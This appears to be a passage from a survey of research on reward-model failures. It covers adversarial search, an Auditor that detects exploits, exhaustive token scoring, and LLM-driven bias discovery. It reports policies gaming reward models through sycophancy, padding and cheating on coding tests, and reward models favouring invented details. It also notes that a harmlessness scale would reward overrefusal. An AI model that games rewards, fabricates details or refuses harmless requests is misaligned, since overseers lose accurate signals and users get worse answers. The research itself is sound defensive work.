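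Pathmanathan and Huang compare how much training data their method uses with how much RRM uses. RRM is meant to make reward models more robust by building extra pairs from the responses already in the dataset.

| Dataset | Original pairs | REFORM | RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 42,537 | 46,790 | 340,296 |
| BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 591,256 |

REFORM adds 10 per cent to the training data, or two variants for each selected pair, while RRM multiplies the data by eight. The REFORM figures imply that every variant ended up in the training set. But REFORM is supposed to discard variants that don't reverse the ranking, and Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the search doesn't always succeed for non-preferred responses. Either the search succeeded unusually often on the training pairs, or the table gives the number of variants before any were discarded.

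They also used the variants without having people check whether the new labels were right. They cite the cost of labelling and suggest that a developer could add this check.

Retraining reduced accuracy on ordinary responses only slightly. The share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranked the same way as the label fell from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on HH-RLHF and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on BeaverTails. On 512 test pairs, those drops are about three pairs and nine pairs, which random variation could easily produce.

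This result depends on training a new reward model from scratch on the original and new data together. Pathmanathan and Huang also tried fine-tuning the existing model on only the new pairs, which takes less compute, but its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.51 per cent, little better than guessing. The abstract describes the second stage of REFORM as fine-tuning, but the good results come from full retraining.

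They tried to rescue the cheaper option with an extra term meant to keep the model's internal state close to its original one, and got 52.32 per cent. The printed formula puts that term inside the same negative sign as the rest of the loss:

loss = −[ log σ(gap) + distance from the original internal state ].

Minimising this would push the internal state further away. If the code follows the printed formula, the experiment didn't test the idea. If the code is right and only the printed formula is wrong, this kind of penalty was too weak to help.

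### How much sturdier the reward model became

To test the repaired models, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama 3 70B edit the preferred test responses in four ways they chose by hand. It padded them with unnecessary words, or it put harmful words in capitals, repeated them, or misspelt them. They measured the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. If a model ranks 324 of 512 pairs correctly before an edit and 162 after it, the drop is 50 per cent.

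On average, the repaired models lost less accuracy than the originals and than models trained with RRM. Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement of 35 to 45 per cent in the abstract of the version they published at the ACL conference in July 2026. If this means that the drop shrank by that proportion, a repair that cut a 50 per cent drop by 40 per cent would leave a 30 per cent drop. The model in the example would then rank 227 of the 512 edited pairs correctly, which is still less than half.

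Results varied by type of edit, and the repair was less successful with capitals. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* shows the difference in individual examples. Each row of this table gives the scores of an edited preferred response and the unedited non-preferred one.

| Edit | Original model: edited response | Original model: other response | Repaired model: edited response | Repaired model: other response |
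|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | −15.44 | 4.50 | 4.53 | 2.44 |
| Harmful words in capitals | −0.34 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Harmful words repeated | −8.38 | 2.08 | 8.75 | 2.84 |

The repaired model ranks the padded and repetitive responses correctly. It still ranks the response in capitals below the other one, but the gap narrows from 1.80 points to 0.45. This is odd, because the search had produced many refusals with strange capitals. Those training examples may not carry over well, since they put the capitals in harmless refusals, while the test put them in whichever response people had preferred. In this example, that response gave advice on manipulating people.

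The last row also shows a possible overcorrection. The repaired model gave the unedited preferred response a score of 3.39, and repeating the response's harmful words raised the score to 8.75. Repeating those words doesn't make the response better, so the repaired model seems to have picked up a preference for repetition, at least here. The test can't detect this because it compares the edited response only with its rival, not with the unedited version. Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal in reward models whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length.

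### Training language models with the repaired reward

Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model that tolerates misspellings and capitals won't encourage a chatbot to write that way, as long as the starting policy rarely writes such text. Training methods keep the policy close to where it started, and best-of-N selection can choose only among responses the policy has written. They tested this on BeaverTails with best-of-16 selection, direct preference optimisation and proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In all three cases, the responses were about as readable as with the original reward model, and Gemini rated them as equally or slightly less harmful. The diversity of responses changed little. Results were similar when they used a Qwen-based reward model to train or select from a Mistral policy.

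This is a better check than most repairs get, since Lamparth and colleagues found that few published repairs had been tested for their effect on a trained language model. It leaves two gaps. The harmfulness scale gives its best mark to a response that declines, so a policy that learned to refuse harmless questions would look like an improvement. Also, one of the printed responses, chosen by best-of-16 selection with the repaired reward model, contains stray characters, misspellings and off-topic advice about impostor syndrome. A single example doesn't show that the repair caused this, but it is the kind of text that a more tolerant reward model might fail to penalize.

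Some evidence counts against the worry about refusals. Pathmanathan and Huang looked at the responses that each reward model rejected while labelling data for direct preference optimisation, and found that the original model had given extremely low scores to some harmless ones. A factual explanation of crack cocaine scored −19.63 with the original model and 6.09 with the repaired one. Advice to an environmental regulator on handling offers of favours went from −11.19 to 9.00. The score for instructions on robbing a petrol station also rose, from −13.44 to −4.75, but stayed negative. The harmless answers rose by more than 20 points and the robbery instructions by less than 9, so the repair did more than add a constant to every score.

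### What a search costs and where it stops

REFORM replaces calls to a large commercial model with calls to models that the researcher runs. For HH-RLHF, the repair needs about 4,250 new responses. At 100 tokens each and five candidates per token, that takes around 2.1 million reward scores. The researcher also has to run the policy, train the two policies and retrain the reward model. The printed code also runs the reward model on the whole text again for every candidate. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* proposes a reward model that scores all the candidates in one call, which would cut the number of calls to a fifth. However, this would have to be the reward model under test, because the search is meant to find that model's failures.

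The number of candidates limits what the search can find. With ten or more instead of five, Pathmanathan and Huang found more non-preferred responses with high scores, but the text became less readable, so they kept five to avoid training on nonsense. The search cannot reach text that the policy would hardly ever write. It may also miss a polite, fluent refusal that the reward model scores low, if adding another capital letter lowers the score faster at every step. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that guarantees would need methods that work on the model's internal representations.

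The failure cases also come without explanations. Pathmanathan and Huang label their examples "capitalization of harmful words", "verbose response" or "misspellings", but they added these labels by hand afterwards, and the response they call verbose is also full of misspellings. To find out which feature lowered the score, a researcher could score one version with only the spelling corrected and another with only the length reduced. Each version changes a named attribute, but the failure case suggests which attributes to try.

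All the experiments used safety data, where refusals are usually safe and compliant answers usually unsafe. On questions about mathematics or style, a policy trained on swapped labels might write answers that are only slightly worse, or just different. Even in safety data, the labels the policies learn from may be wrong.

Each new reward model needs a new search because the model's own scores guide the search. The researcher can reuse the two policies if the preference data stays the same. With new data, the researcher has to retrain them or steer an existing language model instead.

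## Training an adversary and scoring every token

REFORM steers a language model without changing it, so it finds only failures close to what that model would have written. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which trains the language model itself to write failures. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) limits answers to a single token and scores every possible one. Neither method needs an attribute list.

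### Rewarding disagreement between two reward models

A policy that simply maximises the target reward model's score may write perfectly good answers. To get bad answers with high scores, the training needs a second opinion on quality, and Adv-RM takes it from another reward model. Let r₁ be the target's score and r₂ the other model's score, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary's reward for response y to prompt x is

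r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x);

r₁(x, y) − C, otherwise.

T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. C is a constant large enough that an answer scoring below this average always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. The adversary therefore has to write an answer that the target scores above average, and its reward rises as the other model's score for that answer falls.

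The weight λ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments. Suppose one response scores 3.0 with the target and 0.4 with the other model, while a second scores 1.0 and −1.5. The first has the larger gap (2.6 against 2.5), but it is probably good because both models score it above average. With λ = 10, the first earns 3.0 − 10 × 0.4 = −1.0 and the second earns 1.0 + 10 × 1.5 = 16.0.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement indicates poor quality in a simulation where a large reward model stood in for human judgement. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the adversary's responses. Disagreement is therefore a useful signal only when extreme, and Adv-RM keeps only responses whose disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the usual level. In the same simulation, the attack succeeded on 93 per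 cent of training prompts. It succeeded on 16 per cent when the two models had equal weights, and never succeeded without the threshold T(x).

### What the adversary found

The main test used three large reward models that did well on RewardBench. An attack succeeds if the target reward model prefers the adversary's response to another response and a judge prefers the other one. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and two language models judged pairs from 128 prompts. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its last column shows results for the better of two older methods, one that swaps words for synonyms and one that trains a policy against the target for far too long.

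| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Best older method, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron-70B | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron-340B | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

The low figure for Llama-Nemotron-70B with Llama 405B as judge shows how much the reference standard matters. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversary's responses may fool language-model judges too. This judge and target are both Llama models, so they may share a weakness.

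Each target reward model had a different fault. Skywork-Gemma-27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron-70B rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-340B rewarded answers without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly at best from one model to another. These differences are stronger evidence than most of the earlier evidence that new reward models bring unlisted failures. A list that includes clarity or coherence covers these faults only loosely, and a language model told to make an answer less clear might never remove all the punctuation.

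Some failures are even less like ordinary writing. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found strings of fragments from several languages that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2, scored at 43.78 on average. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48 and random gibberish averaged −3.42, so the reward model doesn't score all gibberish highly. The strings are clearly bad answers, so no judge is needed to check them, but a chatbot that training keeps close to its starting point would be unlikely to write them.

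### Errors that both models share

Adv-RM replaces the attribute list with a second reward model, and this creates a blind spot. Suppose each model's score is the true quality q, plus an error s that both models make, plus an error of its own:

r₁ = q + s + e₁ and r₂ = q + s + e₂.

The difference r₁ − r₂ is e₁ − e₂, so the shared error drops out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about larger groups of models: disagreement "is blind to an error shared by all judges". Adv-RM's weighted version behaves even worse here, since

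r₁ − λr₂ = (1 − λ)(q + s) + e₁ − λe₂.

With λ = 10, every point of error that both models share lowers the adversary's reward by 9 points. If both models overrate long answers, the adversary will learn to avoid them. Common biases are the most likely to be shared, so the method is better at finding faults peculiar to one model than widespread ones. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

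Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the average verdict of four language models at first became more accurate on school mathematics problems, but with further training its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

### Retraining in rounds

To repair the target, Bukharin and colleagues pair each of the adversary's responses with an ordinary response that the target scored above average, and label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and then train a new adversary against it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs led to worse language models when they were trained on the reward, perhaps because the adversary's responses are too similar to each other.

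The repair made later training more stable. With real preference data, a policy trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. In the simulation, its best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that quality starts to fall later. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. Two rounds raised the total compute from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

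The attack's failure after two rounds shows only that the reward model now resists this kind of attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) combined four kinds of adversarial training, then edited rejected responses to try to make them outscore the preferred ones. The training cut the success rate of crude character and word edits from 93 to 63 per cent. The success rate of word swaps chosen to suit the context fell only from 99 to 97 per cent, although the average number of edits the attacker needed rose from 49 to 83.

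### Reading exploits from the model's activations

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the second reward model with a detector. They train two models together. The Hacker is a policy that tries to get high scores from a frozen reward model. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal state just before the final score and estimates the probability A that the response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

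r(x, y) + 0.5 log A,

with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. If the Auditor is 89 per cent sure that a response is genuine, the Hacker loses 0.06 points, and if it is only 21 per cent sure, the Hacker loses 0.78.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, and a high score alone doesn't identify them. Beigi and colleagues use the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in the reward model's internal state. If a Hacker response scores above the preferred response but lies in a different direction, it probably earned its score in some other way. They measure this as

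S = (1 − C) G.

C is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. G is the Hacker's score minus the preferred response's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0, the rejected one 0.5, and the Hacker's 5.0. Then G = 3.0 / 1.5 = 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2, and the Hacker's response may be better. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, and the response becomes a training example of an exploit.

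In a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, the reward model scored both groups about equally (0.91 and 0.89). The Auditor gave the genuine responses an average of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21, while GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's internal state therefore contains information about exploits that its score leaves out.

Beigi and colleagues then train a new policy on the score multiplied by A², or A³ for coding tasks. With A², a score of 0.9 becomes 0.71 if A is 0.89 and 0.04 if A is 0.21. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a score of −3 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.12, which would reward the exploit. The table shows their results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B.

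| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Adv-RM | Retraining on the Hacker's examples | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate, per cent | 34.1 | 67.6 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Average length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests, per cent | 3.8 | 56.9 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share, as expected from the arithmetic above. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's examples helped more than Adv-RM, but less than keeping the Auditor in place throughout training.

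The Auditor is less reliable on kinds of exploit it wasn't trained on. Beigi and colleagues measure reliability as the probability that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, where guessing gives 0.5. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reached about 0.75 on length, and vice versa, but an Auditor trained on length reached only 0.55 on cheating in code. The Hacker's exploits carry over to other tasks more easily. After training on coding tasks alone, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, so a search aimed at one failure can increase another. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, and Beigi and colleagues say it may miss faults that come from the preference data itself.

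### Scoring every one-word answer

An adversary finds only some failures, but when answers are very short, a researcher can check every possible answer. The study of inherited value biases described earlier took its one-word search from a 2025 paper, also by Christian and colleagues, which used the same ten reward models and the same question about the greatest thing ever. The search covers about 128,000 tokens for the Llama models and 256,000 for the Gemma models.

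This produces a complete ranking of tokens, and even two reward models from one developer ranked them very differently. Their highest scores showed the split between "love" and "freedom" already described, though the model built on Gemma also scored "sonder" highly, a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. That model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the model built on Llama gave its lowest mainly to fragments of code.

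When the question asked for the best or greatest thing, scores separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative words. When it asked for the worst thing, the reverse was true on average, although only five of the ten models showed this. Christian and colleagues compare this to people focusing mainly on a holiday's attractions when choosing one and mainly on its drawbacks when cancelling one. Developers normally ask people which of two responses is better, so they may be training reward models to distinguish good from excellent more finely than bad from terrible. That would be a poor fit for preventing harm, but the study didn't test this possibility by training a reward model on "which is worse" labels.

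The reward models also gave low scores to the names of some groups of people. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the whole vocabulary. A low score isn't necessarily a failure, because a group's name isn't a sensible answer to the question, but neither are most of the other 128,000 tokens. For an outside comparison, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Of about 7,500 items, visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked the term 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

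In a separate search over short strings, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. Low scores on both suggest that the model penalises any mention of the group, since a model that favoured hostile answers would score the group's name highly on the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues think this may happen because such words appear mostly in rejected, unsafe examples in the training data, but they couldn't check because the developers documented that data poorly.

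Common words also scored higher than rare ones, in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". This is partly because positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues controlled for that, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst".

### Why it stops at one token

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token answers. A computer that scored a million answers per second would need under five hours for the first set and 66 years for the second. The number of possible 100-token answers has more than 500 digits.

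For longer strings, Christian and colleagues therefore used a gradient-based search, which swaps tokens to raise or lower the score but isn't guaranteed to find the highest or lowest possible score. Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical and full of emojis. One of the top answers to "What is the worst thing ever?" ended with "This famous response WINS!" Some patterns from single tokens also appeared in longer strings, such as low scores for code fragments, but Christian and colleagues didn't formally test the framing effect on longer answers.

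The text this search finds is less natural than most of Adv-RM's. Adv-RM's unpunctuated answers are still readable, and a chatbot could plausibly learn to write that way. But Adv-RM returns separate examples, and a person has to notice that they all lack punctuation. A complete ranking lets a researcher test for a pattern directly, for example by comparing the average scores of common and rare words. It also includes good answers with low scores, which Adv-RM doesn't look for.

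Patterns in single tokens may not carry over to whole answers. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that reward models gave higher scores to tokens found only in African American English than to tokens found only in Standard American English. But the models penalised the dialect in full reasoning answers, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. The low scores for names of groups also need to be checked in full answers, for instance by changing only the group's name.

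## Letting a language model propose the attributes

An adversary such as Adv-RM returns failure cases one at a time, and a person has to notice what they have in common. A language model can do this instead, by reading responses with their scores and proposing attributes that might explain the high scores. The researcher then tests each proposed attribute on the reward model. Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) use this approach to search for biases. RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, also uses the test results to train the language model that proposes the attributes.

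Wang and colleagues search for biases, which they define as attributes that raise the score on average (the average gain, R, is above 0) even though the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version with the attribute in less than half of the pairs (J < 0.5). Such attributes are exceptions, because most good qualities raise both numbers and most bad ones lower both.

### From scored samples to candidate attributes

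The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice or for help with a workplace email. One language model invents situations within the topic, and another writes several prompts for each situation. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the target reward model scores the answers.

A language model compares several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and lists features that might separate them. Wang and colleagues don't tell it that they are looking for biases in a reward model, because it might then repeat the well-known ones. They also reverse the scores by subtracting each from the highest in its group. Scores of 5, 3 and −1 become 0, 2 and 6, so the answer that the reward model scored highest appears to be the worst. The language model has to explain what is wrong with that answer, which pushes it towards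 listing undesirable features.

Suggestions from different prompts overlap, so a language model groups them by meaning and keeps one from each group. This leaves up to 64 candidate attributes per topic. These candidates can describe only what appears in at least some of the sampled answers. Wang and colleagues confirmed this limit by planting biases in a reward model.

### Selection and variation

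In each round, GPT-5-mini rewrites answers to 16 or 32 prompts to add a candidate attribute, changing as little else as possible. The original answer is usually the version without the attribute. This saves a rewrite but leaves in side effects of rewriting that a double rewrite would cancel.

Judging takes far more compute than scoring, so the search drops the candidates with the lowest R before the judge compares any pairs. It then drops those with the highest J. Both filters are deliberately loose. The first removes at most 40 per cent of the candidates and the second at most 30 per cent, and neither removes a candidate that already meets the half of the definition it checks.

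The search then has to choose among candidates that do well on different measures. Suppose four of them have these values:

| Candidate | R | J |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.30 |

D is worse than B on both measures. The other three form the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. The search takes these first, then finds the frontier of the remaining candidates, and repeats until it has 16.

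A language model writes four variations of each of the 16 candidates, using the results of that candidate's earlier versions. The 64 new candidates and the 16 old ones then compete in the next round. After five rounds, the search has proposed 64 + 4 × 64 = 320 candidates, and it keeps ten of them.

### Four generations of triple spaces

Wang and colleagues traced the triple-space bias in Skywork-V2-8B back through the search:

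| Generation | Attribute | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Contains repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Contains extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised typing errors and doubled words, so neither was a bias. They survived because the judge rarely picked answers with them, which put them near the frontier. A search that kept only confirmed biases would have dropped this line in the first round. The line began because one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error.

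The values in the table come from small batches used during the search. On new prompts about politics, the gain from triple spaces was larger, between 1.00 and 1.27 depending on which language model did the rewriting. The judge picked the triple-spaced version in 2 per cent of pairs.

Wang and colleagues then measured the bias on all 20 topics. Triple spaces raised the score on 13 topics, by as much as 2.37 for people seeking agreement with a conspiracy theory. They lowered it on the other seven, including by 2.20 for Python questions and 3.68 for workplace emails. With each topic weighted equally, the average gain was only 0.07, so a search over all the topics at once would probably have missed the bias. The measurements don't explain why triple spaces raise the score in a conversation and lower it in an email.

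### Checking the survivors

A search that tries 320 attributes will find some that look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retest the final ten on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). An attribute passes if R is significantly above 0 and J significantly below 0.5 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes tested. The researchers then manually remove duplicates and any attributes they don't consider undesirable. This leaves 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

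Wang and colleagues ran a final test on prompts they had not used in the search. For each candidate, they doubled the median of the three rewriters' p-values and multiplied it by 17. The result had to be below 0.01 for the reward model and, separately, for the judge. The largest p-value doesn't affect the result, so a candidate can pass even if one rewriter gives no evidence for it. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4 give 2 × 0.0002 × 17 = 0.0068, which passes.

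Ten of the 17 passed. In the table, each cell of numbers gives the results for GPT-5-mini, Claude and Grok in that order.

| Topic | What the reward model favours | Gain in score | Judge picks it, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quoting a named official or agency without a source | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18, 14, 8 |
| The model's consciousness | Explaining technical terms in brackets | 2.16, 1.47, 1.54 | 36, 39, 26 |
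| The model's consciousness | Claiming to learn continuously or from interactions | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 12, 11, 12 |
| Political opinions | Opening with a promise of unbiased analysis | 1.16, 1.33, 1.32 | 36, 41, 40 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Conspiracy theories | Treating the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24, 1.05, 0.39 | 22, 36, 9 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggesting a mental health professional in case of distress | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21, 26, 17 |
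| Conspiracy theories | Encouraging the user to gather evidence | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 32, 55, 11 |
| Unethical behaviour | Adding steps for reporting the behaviour | 2.07, 1.77, 0.58 | 12, 33, 16 |
| Unethical behaviour | Describing mistakes that get people caught | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 23, 57, 21 |

Two of the ten attributes are weaker than the test suggests. For the advice to gather evidence, only GPT-5-mini's rewrites meet both parts of the definition. Claude's raised the score, but the judge picked them slightly more often than not, while the judge tended to reject Grok's, which didn't raise the score. The attribute still passed because the test checks the reward model and the judge separately, so a different pair of rewriters can support each part. The attribute about mistakes that get people caught has the same problem, since Grok's gain of 0.12 is too small to distinguish from zero.

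The seven candidates that failed show why several rewriters are useful. For TikTok ideas, replacing short, punchy lines with long paragraphs raised the score by 6.37 when GPT-5-mini did the rewriting, but by only 0.27 with Claude and 0.99 with Grok. GPT-5-mini was the only rewriter during the search, so the search favoured attributes that the reward model scores highly when GPT-5-mini adds them. Another candidate, ending with "Hope this helps!", raised the score by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but the judge preferred neither version.

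The ten biases also depend on a single judge, and people may disagree with some of its verdicts. For example, suggesting a mental health professional to someone who asks about vapour trails could seem kind or insulting. Wang and colleagues print examples so that readers can check whether the rewrites are worse, but they didn't collect ratings from other people. The cost of the judge also limited the experiments to one family of reward models.

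### Invented details

When users asked about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with an unsourced quotation from an official supposedly commenting on the event. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was part of a wider preference, so they wrote a broader attribute by hand that covered any specific, invented details about the event that were not obviously false. The rewriters had to keep each answer at about the same length and could not turn a refusal into an answer.

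The reward model scored answers with invented details 2.52 higher on average, but the judge picked them in only 15.6 per cent of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a predicted 93 per cent chance that people would prefer the answer with the invented details. The gain is about twice that from the unsourced quotation.

A chatbot is more likely to pick up this bias than triple spacing, because language models already invent details and rarely put three spaces between words. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards like this help explain an earlier finding that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate. They didn't test this by training a language model on the reward.

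### Does iteration help?

The triple-space example suggests that several rounds of variation can find biases that a single round would miss. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each proposed 320 candidates. One used five rounds with four variations per survivor, and another used three rounds with eight. The last proposed all its candidates before any testing, with four variations of each of the 64 starting attributes.

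Each search's score was the sum of the gains R of the biases it found, with a discount for any bias that resembled a stronger one. For example, two biases with gains of 2.0 and 1.5 total 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 2.15 if their descriptions have a similarity of 0.9, and 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 3.2 if the similarity is 0.2. The five-round search generally scored highest, followed by the three-round search.

The evidence is thin because Wang and colleagues ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any surviving attributes. The ranking was roughly consistent across those topics, but a search's result can depend on one typing error in one sampled answer, so another run could easily turn out differently. Wang and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

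### Training a model to explain the scores

Each search by Wang and colleagues starts from scratch, even when an earlier search has tested hundreds of attributes on the same reward model. In RewardExplainer, He and colleagues instead use test results to train a small language model, the explainer. Given a prompt and two scored responses, the explainer learns to name the behaviours that made the reward model prefer one of them. It can use any short description, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

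He and colleagues first train the explainer to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 response pairs. The explainer then proposes behaviours for 4,000 more pairs, and they test each behaviour with two edits. GPT-5.4-mini adds or strengthens the behaviour in the lower-scoring response, and removes or weakens it in the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passes only if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. For each pair, they combine the behaviours that pass into a preferred explanation and an equal number that fail into a rejected one. They then train the explainer on these preferences with direct preference optimisation.

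In one example, the prompt asks "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed attribute is that the answer comes before any context. The weaker response is muddled, since it mentions cattle having wings and then denies that they can fly. When the editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The stronger response already opened by denying that cattle can fly, and its score fell from 7.06 to 5.75 when the editor moved that statement to the end. The attribute therefore passed both tests. But the first edit also clarified a confused answer, so some of the gain may come from correctness rather than position. The second edit is cleaner evidence because the answer stayed correct and little changed except its position.

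The table adds the explainer, built here on Qwen3-4B, to the earlier comparison of the 15-attribute list and GPT-4o. It shows the percentage of names that passed both tests.

| Target reward model | 15-attribute list | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21 | 36 | 32 | 48 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23 | 35 | 27 | 41 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19 | 38 | 38 | 43 |

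When trained only by imitation, the explainer was no better than GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the reward model's feedback. The result held across three training runs on RM-Mistral-7B, where the explainer averaged 43.8 per cent, about 6 points higher than GPT-4o.

If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the two edits were independent, 25 per cent of names would pass the test by chance. The trained explainer does much better, but more than half of its names fail. The test accepts any change in the right direction, so a rise of 0.01 counts as much as a rise of 5. Requiring a minimum change would make the test stricter.

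OpenAI models made the edits in both training and evaluation, so the explainer could have learned to suggest behaviours that these editors tend to add in a way that raises scores, as GPT-5-mini did with the TikTok paragraphs. Repeating the evaluation with an editor model from another company would test this.

### Six biases and a repair

To look for biases, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a name only if it passed both tests and the reward model's choice disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the names into six biases:

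- padding an answer with restatements of the same content
- using more formal or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- adding neighbouring topics that the user didn't ask about
- using more forceful wording, such as "should expect" in place of "can expect"
- attaching a numerical level of confidence.

He and colleagues describe this as discovery without predefined categories, but the explainer's training included clues to some of the biases. GPT-4o wrote the first training explanations, and its instructions listed possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence, which cover at least three of the six biases. About a fifth of the training pairs also came from two datasets chosen for their examples of reward hacking. The biases toward repeating the user's details and adding neighbouring topics are less obvious from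 that list, and more specific than most of Jiang and colleagues' fifteen attributes.

The bias names are specific enough to use for generating training data. For each bias, He and colleagues took 500 preference pairs and had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response. They then used a separate GPT-4o call to keep only the pairs in which the preferred response was still better and lacked the bias. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of 3,000 pairs passed this check and a length limit. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and fine-tuned the reward model on the result. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

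He and colleagues tested the repair on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of good and flawed responses from *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026). The flaws fall into five groups: fake authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, answers to a different question, and polished writing that hides errors. In the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, the good and flawed responses have almost the same average length, so a preference for length can't explain the errors. They also used JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, and JudgeBench, which measures general ability. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

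| Reward model | Version | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
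| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | Targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

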